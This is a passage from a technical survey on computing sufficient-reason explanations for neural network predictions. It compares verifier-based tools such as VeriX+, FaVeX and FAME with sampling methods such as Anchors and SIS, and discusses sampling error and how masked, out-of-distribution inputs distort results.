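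Suppose the predicted class leads by 0.5 + ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 0.2), where v can be anything from −1 to 1. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.8, so bounding them separately shows only that the lead is at least −0.3, which doesn't rule out a change in the prediction. Splitting the range at v = 0 and v = 0.2 makes both units linear in each part. The lead is then 0.5 in the first part, at least 0.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third, so the prediction can't change. Two units needed three parts here, but in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of units.

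Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) present VeriX+, a faster successor to their earlier VeriX, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX deleted pixels one at a time, starting with those whose removal or inversion had the least effect on the model's confidence. VeriX+ lets each pixel vary on its own within ε, calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score, and tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first because they are the least likely to matter.

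VeriX+ also frees features in batches. It tries half of them at once and splits the half only if the check fails. If only the last of 1,024 features is needed, this takes 20 checks instead of 1,024. Batching is slower when every feature is needed, taking roughly one and a half checks per feature instead of one. It returns the same subset as deleting features one at a time in the same order. A third change is to test the most likely rival class first, because a check ends once it finds any class that can replace the prediction.

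The following averages are for a small convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, with 1,024 pixels per image and ε at 0.01:

| Version | Pixels in the reason | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 569 | 1,898 |
| with the likeliest rival first | 569 | 1,313 |
| and binary search | 569 | 394 |
| and the order from bounds | 356 | 251 |
| the same, with QuickXplain instead of binary search | 355 | 330 |

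QuickXplain is an older algorithm that also works in halves, but if it can't free the first half, it tries the second before splitting either. This changes the order of deletion and can lead to a smaller subset. With VeriX's original order, QuickXplain reduced the average subset from 569 pixels to 506. With the better order, it reduced the average by less than one pixel and took longer, so it seems useful mainly when the order is poor.

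Changing only the order cut the reasons from 569 to 356 pixels. Unless unfinished checks explain much of the difference, subset-minimal reasons for these images can be more than 200 pixels larger than the smallest ones. On MNIST the new order cut only 5 to 7 pixels, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the reasons there were already close to the smallest possible.

### Reusing work from earlier checks

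Consecutive checks often differ by only one feature. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a system that uses this similarity by storing how the verifier split the problem in one check and starting the next check from the same parts. These parts still cover every case when another feature becomes free, but the verifier has to prove each one again.

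FaVeX also reuses the search for inputs that change the prediction. If one search ends at an input that almost changes the prediction, the next search starts from that input and varies only the newly freed feature. FaVeX stops trying batches once a single feature has failed its check, because further runs of removable features are unlikely.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units and ε = 0.1, deletion took 688 seconds when it tested one feature at a time and 477 seconds with binary search. Storing the splits cut this to 275 seconds, the narrower search then cut it to 55, and ending batching cut it to 30. The reason had 287 pixels in every case. For a network with about 230,000 units, storing the splits saved almost no time on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible splits, which makes those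 stored from an earlier check unlikely to help in a later one.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store stronger information, called conflicts. A conflict is a combination of unit states, such as unit 3 active and unit 7 inactive, that the verifier has found cannot occur for any input that changes the prediction. The verifier skips these combinations in later checks. But a conflict is guaranteed to hold in a later check only if that check's input range lies within the earlier one. This is the case when a batch fails and the next check frees only half of it, but not when a check succeeds and the next one frees more features. Across three verification tasks, including finding minimal sufficient subsets, the method was up to 1.9 times as fast as starting each check afresh.

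### Freeing many features from one set of bounds

Checking each feature separately and then freeing every one that passes would be faster still, but it is unsound. At (1, 1, 0), Φ stays at 1 if only x1 or only x3 varies, but if both vary, the input (0, 1, 1) changes the output to 0.

FAME, the system of Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids this mistake by adding up the possible effects of all the freed features. It calculates a linear upper bound on how far each rival class can catch up with the predicted one. Suppose the only rival trails by at least 10, and four pixels could close the gap by at most 2, 3, 4 and 6. Freeing the first three closes it by at most 9, so they can all be freed together. Adding the fourth would raise the total to 15, and the bound would no longer guarantee the prediction.

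With several rivals, the set of freed pixels must stay within a separate budget for each rival, and finding the largest such set is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule instead. It calculates the largest share of any budget that each pixel could use up, then frees the pixel with the smallest share. In a single round, the greedy reasons averaged fewer than ten pixels more than those from an exact solver, and FAME found them at least nine times as fast.

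Bounds for an image are very loose when every pixel can vary. FAME therefore computes them assuming that at most m pixels vary at once, which is enough to justify freeing as many as m. It then recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and repeats the process. At the end, it can pass the remaining pixels to VeriX+, which frees any that FAME kept only because its bounds were too loose.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared this combination with VeriX+ alone on four small networks. The combination gave smaller reasons on three of them, for example 114 pixels instead of 160 on a convolutional network for MNIST. On the fourth, a traffic-sign network, it gave larger reasons (333 pixels instead of 313) but took 9 seconds instead of 56. The MNIST results make it less likely that VeriX+ alone was already close to the smallest reasons there. But Boumazouza and colleagues also got larger reasons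 from VeriX+ than Wu and colleagues had reported for the same kind of network and ε (280 pixels against 180 in one case), so the set-ups may not be fully comparable.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, on which the exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, with ε at 2/255. The average for the full procedure, which includes a final pass over single pixels, is only 241. They do not explain why this average is lower, although the final pass can only free more pixels. The average reason contains 548 pixels by the first average and 783 by the second, and no exact method checked whether the reasons were minimal.

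### Networks with a simpler structure

All these systems take the network as given. For a neural additive model, in which each feature's curve is a small network, even a smallest reason can be found just by ranking the features by how far each could lower the total. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier to narrow down the lowest point of each curve.

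Bounds on how much each feature could lower the total are enough to rank the features. If one feature could lower it by between 2 and 3, and another by between 1 and 1.5, the first ranks higher wherever the true values lie. The verifier halves the intervals for all the features in parallel until they no longer overlap. A second binary search then finds how many of the top features must be fixed. For 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the whole model.

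| Data | Smallest reason | Deletion, least sensitive features first |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

On the breast cancer data, deletion produced reasons four times as long as the smallest ones. The gap of one or two features that Ignatiev and colleagues measured therefore does not hold in general, even for tables with few features. The new method was slower than deletion on the home-equity loans because sorting the features took more time than it saved.

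Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the curve. This took five to seven seconds, but only 31% of the resulting reasons for the credit data and 25% for the loans were sufficient. Sampling can miss a dip between two points, even on a curve with a single input.

The tradeoff is that additive models are less accurate, because they can't represent an effect that depends on two features together. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow components that depend on several features. They prove that finding a smallest reason is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks, even when each component is limited to a fixed number of features.

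They regain an efficient method by requiring reasons to be "strongly sufficient", which means a reason must hold even if an input outside it takes different values in different components. Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1), with x1 and x3 fixed and x2 free to vary. One component depends on x1 and x2, and contributes −2 if x2 is 0 and 3 if it is 1. The other depends on x2 and x3, and contributes 3 if x2 is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so {x1, x3} is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the total falls to −2 − 2 = −4 when x2 is 0 in the first component and 1 in the second.

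The verifier can now analyze each component separately. A subset passes if the components' largest possible losses add up to no more than the model's margin, and a solver can search for the smallest subset that passes. The result is always sufficient, but it may be larger than the smallest ordinary reason. Refaeli and colleagues' second method finds the smallest ordinary reason if the components share few features. Across nine benchmarks, their methods gave much smaller reasons than deletion did, and the models being explained were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

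### Timeouts, small ranges and the present limit

If the verifier times out while checking a feature, the deletion algorithm has to keep that feature, because freeing it without a proof could make the result insufficient. The result is therefore still sufficient, but even one timeout removes the guarantee that it is minimal. For example, if the first check on Φ timed out in the order x1, x2, x3, the algorithm would keep x1, remove x2 and keep x3. The result {x1, x3} is sufficient but contains a superfluous feature.

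On large networks, timeouts affect the entire reason. De Palma and colleagues applied standard deletion to a seven-layer convolutional network with a limit of 60 seconds per check. It kept 452 of the 784 pixels on MNIST after about four hours per image, and 731 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10 after about seven hours. It kept every one of these pixels because the check timed out, not because the verifier found an input showing that the pixel was needed.

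FaVeX therefore has a second mode that puts features whose checks time out into a separate group of unknowns and lets them vary in later checks. Letting more features vary makes it easier to find inputs that change the prediction. For the same MNIST images, the average reason had 457 pixels, of which 249 were unknown. For each of the other 207, the verifier found an input that changes the prediction when that pixel, the removed pixels and the unknown pixels are all allowed to vary.

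Only the two groups together are proven sufficient. The 207 pixels are easier to look at, and De Palma and colleagues show a digit where these pixels indicate a recognisable change into another digit. If the 207 pixels were sufficient by themselves, they would be a subset-minimal reason, but the verifier couldn't determine whether they are sufficient. They may not all be necessary either, because the changes FaVeX found may depend on the unknown pixels.

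FaVeX's results for MNIST show how the time grows with the network:

| ReLU units | Range ε | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255, of which 94 unknown | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457, of which 249 unknown | 74 minutes |

The table is a rough guide, because the last row averages only three images and the ranges differ. The two larger networks had also been trained to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues say that computing a reason currently takes about an hour per image for such networks with tens of millions of parameters, and that these networks are small for many applications.

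A smaller ε makes the checks easier but narrows what they prove. With ε at 0.05, a reason guarantees nothing about an image in which one left-out pixel has changed by 0.06. The size of the reason also partly measures the network's robustness. When Wu and colleagues trained a second MNIST network on adversarial examples, the share of correctly classified images whose smallest reason is empty rose from 4% to 52%. For the rest, the average reason shrank from 177 pixels to 128.

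These systems all handle feedforward networks, mostly with ReLU units. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify, and De Palma and colleagues expect that the methods may need substantial changes to handle text, because words don't vary continuously. Solver-based work on transformers has so far addressed narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check whether a small circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated domain. Such a proof covers only the circuit on that domain, so it doesn't identify which words of a prompt are sufficient for the full model's output.

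## How do sampling methods search, and why do they return poor subsets?

Sampling methods need only a model's outputs, so they can explain models that no verifier can handle, including language models. They test a subset by running the model on one or more mixed inputs, and they search only a small part of the 2^n subsets. The subsets they return may contain superfluous features, omit important ones or change from run to run. No fast method can guarantee a subset close to the smallest size on every input, but many of these faults have more specific causes. In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur compared two sampling methods, Anchors and sufficient input subsets (SIS), with networks trained to output sufficient reasons for their own predictions. The two methods search in opposite directions and fail in different ways.

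### Anchors: adding one condition at a time

Anchors returns a rule, such as "no priors, no prison violations and crime not against property" for the prediction "not rearrested" in a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested. It measures a rule's precision and coverage on randomly altered versions of the input. Precision is the probability in the definition of a probabilistic sufficient reason, and coverage is the share of altered inputs to which the rule applies. Anchors looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that if the altered inputs are uniformly random, this is the same as looking for the smallest subset, since each extra condition halves the coverage when features are binary.

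The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round, it forms candidates by adding each unused feature to the current rule, then estimates their precision by sampling. Sampling every candidate equally would waste most samples on clearly poor ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for choosing among options whose average rewards are unknown. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision, and repeatedly samples the candidate with the highest estimate and whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. If the first candidate's precision is at least 0.72 and no other candidate's is above 0.80, the first can be at most 0.08 worse than the best. This is within the usual tolerance of 0.1, so sampling stops.

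A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad choice. Anchors therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round, and returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that pass. It drops any candidate that covers less than the best passing rule found so far, because adding conditions can't increase coverage.

Search time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. In the *MAnchors* experiments, an explanation took 0.18 seconds on average for boosted trees, 61 seconds for an image classifier and 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model that judged short film reviews. *MAnchors* saves unfinished rules and adapts them to similar inputs, so the search doesn't start from the empty rule. This cut the time for Llama to 59 seconds, but the average rule grew from 4.3 words to 5.4. Some reused words suited the new review poorly, and the search had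 to add others to reach the required precision.

### Do anchors help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. LIME, an earlier method from the same team, fits a linear model near the input and reports its weights. For a model of income and a model of recidivism, the students saw ten predictions, then one explanation and later a second. Before and after each explanation, they predicted the model's output for ten new cases, or chose "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. They also predicted how another model would answer 20 questions about each of two images.

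The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, followed in brackets by the percentage of cases that the students answered at all.

| Shown | Income | Recidivism | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% (80%) | 83% (64%) | 62% (40%) | 68% (31%) |
| One LIME explanation | 68% (89%) | 98% (55%) | 58% (72%) | 76% (54%) |
| One anchor | 100% (43%) | 98% (25%) | 93% (32%) | 99% (27%) |

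Students who saw an anchor were rarely wrong, but they also answered fewer questions. Multiplying the two averages for the income model shows that they got about 43% of all cases right and none wrong with an anchor, compared with 61% right and 28% wrong with LIME. The anchor helped the students recognise when they didn't know the answer, which is useful if wrong predictions are harmful. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per income prediction instead of 28.5. The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. For income, the share of correct answers was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME, but for recidivism it was 96% and 73%.

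One anchor usually applies to a small share of cases. In a separate test with simulated users, on three datasets and three kinds of model, the average anchor applied to 1.1% to 28.6% of new cases. When it applied, its prediction matched the model's 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, close to or above the 95% target. These high match rates are compatible with the many exceptions found in the solver check by Ignatiev and colleagues, because the simulated users saw only real cases from the datasets.

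### Sufficient input subsets: masking one feature at a time

SIS, the method of Carter and colleagues, starts from the whole input. It needs a score, such as the predicted probability of the class, and a threshold τ that the score must reach. Each left-out feature takes its average value, so a single run of the model is enough to test a subset. The method works as follows:

1. Start with every feature visible. Try masking each one, and mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until no feature is visible.
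2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
3. Mask this subset permanently and repeat steps 1 and 2 with the remaining features. Stop when these together score below τ.

Step 1 keeps removing features after the score falls below τ because the score may rise again. Carter and colleagues found such dips on MNIST digits.

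With p features, the first round of masking takes p runs of the model, the next takes p − 1, and so on. One pass therefore takes p(p + 1)/2 runs, or 307,720 for a digit with 784 pixels. Finding k subsets takes on the order of p²k runs. The runs within a round are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, which leaves on the order of pk batches.

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the result. First, removing any single feature from a returned subset lowers the score below τ, and no smaller subset encountered in step 1 of the pass that produced it reached τ. Second, masking all the returned subsets together lowers the score below τ, unless they contain every feature, so the search hasn't missed a sufficient subset among the remaining features. Neither proposition guarantees that any returned subset is the smallest.

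Carter and colleagues tested SIS on text, DNA and images. On beer reviews, they compared it with subsets built from the words ranked highest by LIME and other weighting methods. At the same length as the SIS subsets, these often fell well short of the threshold, and they had to be longer to reach it. This comparison favours SIS because SIS chooses words by the same masked score that the test uses. The DNA experiment used a more independent standard, the known binding patterns of proteins. Across 422 networks, each trained to predict whether a certain protein binds to a stretch of DNA, the SIS subsets were closer to these patterns than those of the other methods.

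SIS also showed that two networks with similar accuracy on MNIST digits relied on different pixels. For the digit 4, a convolutional network relied on a few connected strokes, while a simpler network relied on pixels spread across the digit. A subset sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other.

### How greedy search misses the smallest subset

Suppose a model has three features and τ is 0.5. The score depends on which features are visible:

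| Visible features | Score |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.9 |
| {1, 2} | 0.85 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 0.8 |
| {3} | 0.6 |
| {1} or {2} | 0.3 |

SIS masks feature 3 first, because that leaves a score of 0.85, while masking either of the others leaves 0.8. It then masks features 1 and 2. Restoring one of them gives a score of only 0.3, but restoring both gives 0.85, so SIS returns {1, 2}. Feature 3 alone would have been enough, but SIS finds it only on the second pass. SIS makes this mistake because feature 3 adds the least when the other two are visible, even though it scores highest on its own.

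Taking the shortest subset from the whole collection would solve the problem here, but not always. If {1, 2} scored 0.45 and the other two pairs scored 0.4, SIS would again mask feature 3 first, but no pair would reach 0.5, so it would return all three features. That would leave no features for a second pass, so SIS would never return {3}. Both propositions would still hold, since removing any one feature would lower the score below 0.5, but single deletions don't prove subset-minimality when the filler is fixed.

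Requiring the subsets to be disjoint can hide alternatives too. Robin, the applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's college example, has five reasons with three features each. There are only five features, so any two of these reasons overlap, and a disjoint collection could contain only one of them.

Anchors tests single features first, so it would find {3} at once in both versions of the example. It does poorly when features matter only in combination. In the earlier 1,000-feature model, which compares xi with xj, no single feature stands out. Keeping ten candidates helps little, because ten features chosen at random include xi or xj only about 2% of the time. SIS has less trouble with combinations because it starts with all the features visible, so if a decision needs two features together, masking either one lowers the score immediately.

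*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) measured how much the shortcuts in Anchors change its results on text by comparing it with an exhaustive search. Overlap was the number of words the two results shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For simple if-then rules and decision trees, the overlap was 1.00, so the results were identical. For three other kinds of model, it was 0.87 to 0.93 on restaurant reviews averaging 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp reviews averaging 133. Search error explains only part of the difference, because the exhaustive version also estimated precision from samples, and it chose the most precise of the shortest rules, while Anchors may choose another that meets the precision threshold.

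Rules with superfluous conditions seem to be rare for tabular data. When Ignatiev and colleagues checked anchors with a solver, at most 1.7% of the anchors on any dataset both held for every input and had a superfluous condition. But on most of the datasets, few anchors held for every input, and they didn't check the rest for superfluous conditions. In a set of German credit records, at least one anchor contained all 21 features, although no subset-minimal reason that the solver found there had more than 15.

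### Searching all pixels at once, or by region

If a model's gradients are available, a search can adjust all the pixels together. Each pixel gets a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps it and 0 replaces it with the filler. The search changes the weights in small steps to keep the class score high and the total weight low. One gradient calculation covers every pixel, so this can take far fewer runs than SIS. But a pixel with a weight of 0.5 is a blend of its original value and the filler, so the weights have to be rounded to get a subset. The rounded subset may score differently from the blended image, so it needs its own test. Carter and colleagues also warn that a related search, for a small set of features whose removal changes the decision, can find adversarial artefacts that are hard to interpret.

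Causal occlusion methods hide parts of an image and check whether the class changes, so they don't need gradients. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for a minimal set of pixels that preserves the class when a fixed value hides the others. Computing these sets and several related ones took about six seconds per image for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. In one case, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybird was enough for the class "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more pixels of it changed the class to "eft", a young newt. A method that adds pixels until the class first appears can therefore stop at a subset that no longer gives that class when a few more pixels are revealed.

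Anchors makes searching an image manageable by dividing it into superpixels, small regions that it keeps or replaces as a whole. One pass of SIS over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image would take about 1.26 billion runs of the model, compared with 1,275 for 50 regions. But the result must consist of whole regions. If ten pixels in two regions are enough for the prediction, the best possible answer is both regions, or about 2,000 pixels. No search over the same regions could return a smaller subset, though dividing the image more finely could make one available.

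For text, dividing the input too finely causes a different problem, because a rule can pass the precision threshold while omitting a word the model needs. By default, the official Anchors software replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder with probability 1/2, and treats repeated words separately. Suppose a model calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, fixing "good" alone gives a precision of 1/2, so the rule needs both words. If "very" occurs five times, at least one copy remains with probability 31/32, or about 0.97, so the rule "good" passes the threshold of 0.95. With four copies, the probability is 15/16, or about 0.94, and the rule fails.

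Lopardo and colleagues saw this when they ran the software 100 times for each case. When they added a fifth "very", the word usually disappeared from the anchor. This results from the sampling rather than the search, because "good" is the smallest subset under this way of sampling. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need "very". Replacing all copies of a word together, as LIME does, would keep the precision of "good" at 1/2 however often "very" occurs.

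### Errors from too few samples

Even with suitable features and a thorough search, the estimates of precision can be wrong. The candidate with the highest estimate is often one that got favourable samples. In each round, Anchors may choose a candidate whose precision is up to 0.1 below the best, so it may add a weak feature and then need another to reach the threshold. Before accepting a rule, it keeps sampling until it has established with statistical confidence whether the precision is above or below the threshold. Sampling error is therefore more likely to affect which features enter the rule than whether the finished rule meets the threshold.

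Lopardo and colleagues showed this with a linear text classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero. An exhaustive search with exact precisions would never choose the word, because it can't change the output. Yet it appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors from 100 runs on the same review. These four anchors came from a small share of the runs, but someone who ran the software once and got one of them would have no sign that the word was irrelevant.

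Lopardo and colleagues prove that the exhaustive search chooses the same rule with estimated precisions as with exact ones if the best rule is clearly ahead, the threshold is slightly stricter, and every estimate is accurate enough, which at the standard threshold means an error below 0.0125. For an 11-word review, their bound gives about 36,000 samples per candidate for 95% confidence that all the estimates are this accurate. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case and every possible rule.

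In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked Anchors' reported precision without relying on its samples. They used small binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. A program estimated how many inputs match a rule and how many of those get the same prediction. On data about income, loans and recidivism, the reported precision was fairly accurate in some cases and rather inaccurate in others.

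Sampling error may explain only part of this. One of the two experiments counted all combinations of feature values equally, while Anchors fills in the left-out features from real records, so the experiment's precision could differ from Anchors' even if both were exact. The other counted only inputs near the one being explained, but may have defined "near" differently from Anchors.

### Predictions that are too close or too easy

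Some explanations are poor because the prediction is close to the decision boundary, where the model changes from one class to another. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom the income model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor contained nine of the 12 features, including his age, race, marital status and occupation. The rule may be accurate, but it applies to very few other people and shows little except that the prediction was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

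Far from the boundary, too many short rules pass. The software doesn't always choose the most precise of them, so the result is partly random. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors for linear classifiers with the same number of words picked by their theory, which selects those with the largest weights after adjusting for how rare each word is. On Yelp reviews, the overlap was 0.35 overall but 0.80 for reviews on which the model's confidence was below 0.75. For a ten-layer neural network on film reviews, the figures were 0.55 and 0.81. If the anchor changes from run to run, the model may therefore be so confident that many different words would be enough, and the changes are not a sign that it is uncertain.

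The required confidence also affects the size of the subset. Kelly and Chockler describe a photograph that ResNet50 classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels preserved the class with a confidence of only 0.04, because every other class scored even lower. If the subset also has to preserve the original confidence exactly, it grows to 82% of the image. The small subset doesn't account for the model's confidence, and the larger one covers too much of the image to show which part mattered. A threshold between the two may give a more useful subset, but the user has to choose that threshold, and the subset's size depends on the choice.

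## Why do unrealistic inputs mislead the search?

Even an exhaustive search with exact probabilities can return a misleading subset, because each test runs the model on a mixed input that may be unlike anything in its training data (an "out-of-distribution" input). Training adjusts a model to give the right outputs on its training examples, and this usually carries over to similar inputs, but it does little to determine the output for a photograph with 95% of its pixels painted grey.

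Mixed inputs are often unrealistic because real features depend on one another. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, a 2020 paper on attribution methods, explains that if d hidden factors generate n features, the data satisfy n − d constraints, and mixing two inputs generally breaks them. For example, any two of an applicant's age, year of birth and year of application nearly determine the third. If we take the age from one record and both years from another, the three values are usually inconsistent.

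A test on an unrealistic input can reject a subset that contains all the relevant evidence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision model correctly classifies as "tumor". When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A search for a sufficient reason would have to keep some of those irrelevant parts, making the reason too large.

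The pattern of the mask can suggest a class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that convolutional networks seem to base predictions on the masking pattern instead of the visible part of the image. In an example that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, a network classifies a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when randomly placed squares are missing. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing random squares lowered accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. If masking only removed information, we would expect the opposite.

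A test can also accept a subset that contains no real evidence, and searching for the smallest subset makes this more likely. If only one in a billion of an MNIST digit's ten-pixel subsets kept the prediction by accident, that would still be 20 trillion subsets. A practical search tests few subsets, but it moves towards any that keep the score high with few features, including those that do so by accident. A smaller subset also leaves more of the input as filler, which takes the test inputs further from the training data. Bassan and colleagues likewise warn that searching for the smallest subset may make the problem worse.

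### Three models that agree on all the data

Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, so the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). One model returns x1, another returns x2, and a third returns "x1 AND x2". All three agree on every realistic input, so no accuracy test on real data can distinguish them.

| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Smallest reason at (1, 1) |
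|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {x1} |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | {x2} |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {x1, x2} |

The reasons differ only because the models give different outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. So what decides those outputs?

Suppose a linear classifier returns 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is at least 0, and is trained by plain gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little to reduce the error. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, they might end at 5.1 and 4.9, with b = −5. The total is then 0.1 at (1, 0) and −0.1 at (0, 1), so the model returns the value of x1 and its smallest reason is {x1}. Swapping the two starting weights makes it {x2}. If b ends at −5.5 instead, both totals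 are negative and the smallest reason is {x1, x2}. All three models have the same training data and make the same predictions on it. The explanation depends on the random start and on details of training that nobody chose with inputs like (1, 0) in mind.

Someone could also deliberately choose a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs to hide what it relies on. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack on Shapley values in which a model relies only on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. Changing the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs is enough to remove that feature's weight from the explanation. A similar attack should work against sufficiency tests that use a fixed filler or independent random values, if most of the mixed inputs are unrealistic. It would not work against a test that tries every value, because that test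 includes the realistic inputs on which the sensitive feature changes the outcome.

### How unfamiliar are masked texts?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured the problem for text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on two tasks, judging how two sentences are logically related (SNLI) and judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in five ways and measured how far accuracy fell. Because all five ways removed the same tokens, the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each kind of replacement is to the model.

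| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MASK token | a special token replaces it | among the best two |
| Attention mask | it stays in place, but the model's calculations skip it | among the best two |
| Slice out | the remaining text closes up around the gap | up to 4.7 points below attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | zeros replace the numbers that represent it | up to 10.5 points below MASK (BERT, film reviews) |
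| Marginalize | a language model suggests replacements, and the predictions are averaged | regularly more than 10 points below the best |

The last result is surprising, because plausible words should make the most realistic inputs. But a plausible word can also be misleading evidence. If "dull" is removed from "the film was dull", a language model may well replace it with "great". Hase and colleagues also used only one random removal for this method, which was slow to run, but took a majority vote over ten for the others. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity for the first four methods, but a doubtful one for the fifth.

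Accuracy falls when tokens are removed partly because the ordinary model has not learned to use the remaining words in that form. When Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on sentences with tokens removed, its accuracy on such sentences rose by up to 22.9 points. The remaining words therefore contained enough information for many more correct answers than the ordinary model gave.

They then searched for small subsets of tokens that preserve the model's confidence in its prediction. Their best search method starts from ten random subsets of each text, tries swapping kept tokens for removed ones, and accepts only swaps that improve the result. The next table shows how many percentage points of confidence the model lost with these subsets, averaged over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. A negative number means the model was more confident with the subset than with the whole text.

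| Dataset | Ordinary model | Model also trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.2 | −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.8 | −20.3 |
| FEVER | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | −10.2 | −9.8 |

On SNLI, the ordinary model seems much easier to explain. Even picking the best of many random subsets gave −1.5, almost as good as the best search, so subsets that preserve the model's confidence must be common. For the model that had seen masked texts, the best subsets lost about 14 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find tokens that push the confidence to an extreme, and that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

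The other four datasets don't show this effect for sufficiency. One possible reason is that their texts come with a question or claim that the tests never masked, and most of the documents are hundreds of tokens long, so the model always had plenty of text left. An SNLI example has only about 24 tokens, and keeping 5% leaves two. In the opposite test, which removes the most important tokens and measures the loss of confidence, the ordinary model's loss was larger on all five datasets. The evidence is therefore strongest for tiny subsets, which are also what a search for the smallest reason ends up with.

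Hase and colleagues also argue that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs mislead readers, who expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to use features as evidence. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a method explains each prediction by replacing the word with MASK. Every test then uses the same input, a lone MASK token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. The output for this token depends on the model's initial state and the training settings, so the explanation partly reflects these instead of what the model learned about words. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

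### Is an odd subset still a fact about the model?

The sufficiency test shows the model's actual output even when the input is strange, and Hase and colleagues accept this. An older objection to masking was that nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliarity caused a change in the prediction. Hase and colleagues reply that for a particular trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features caused the change. A model for which the masked input was familiar would be a different model. They object to what people take the explanation to mean.

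Researchers describe this as a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". *ExplainerPFN* (2026) credits the distinction to a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues. An explanation that is true to the model may use any input, however implausible. One that is true to the data follows how features occur together, as conditional sampling does. It would therefore treat either of the two equal features alone as sufficient for all three models.

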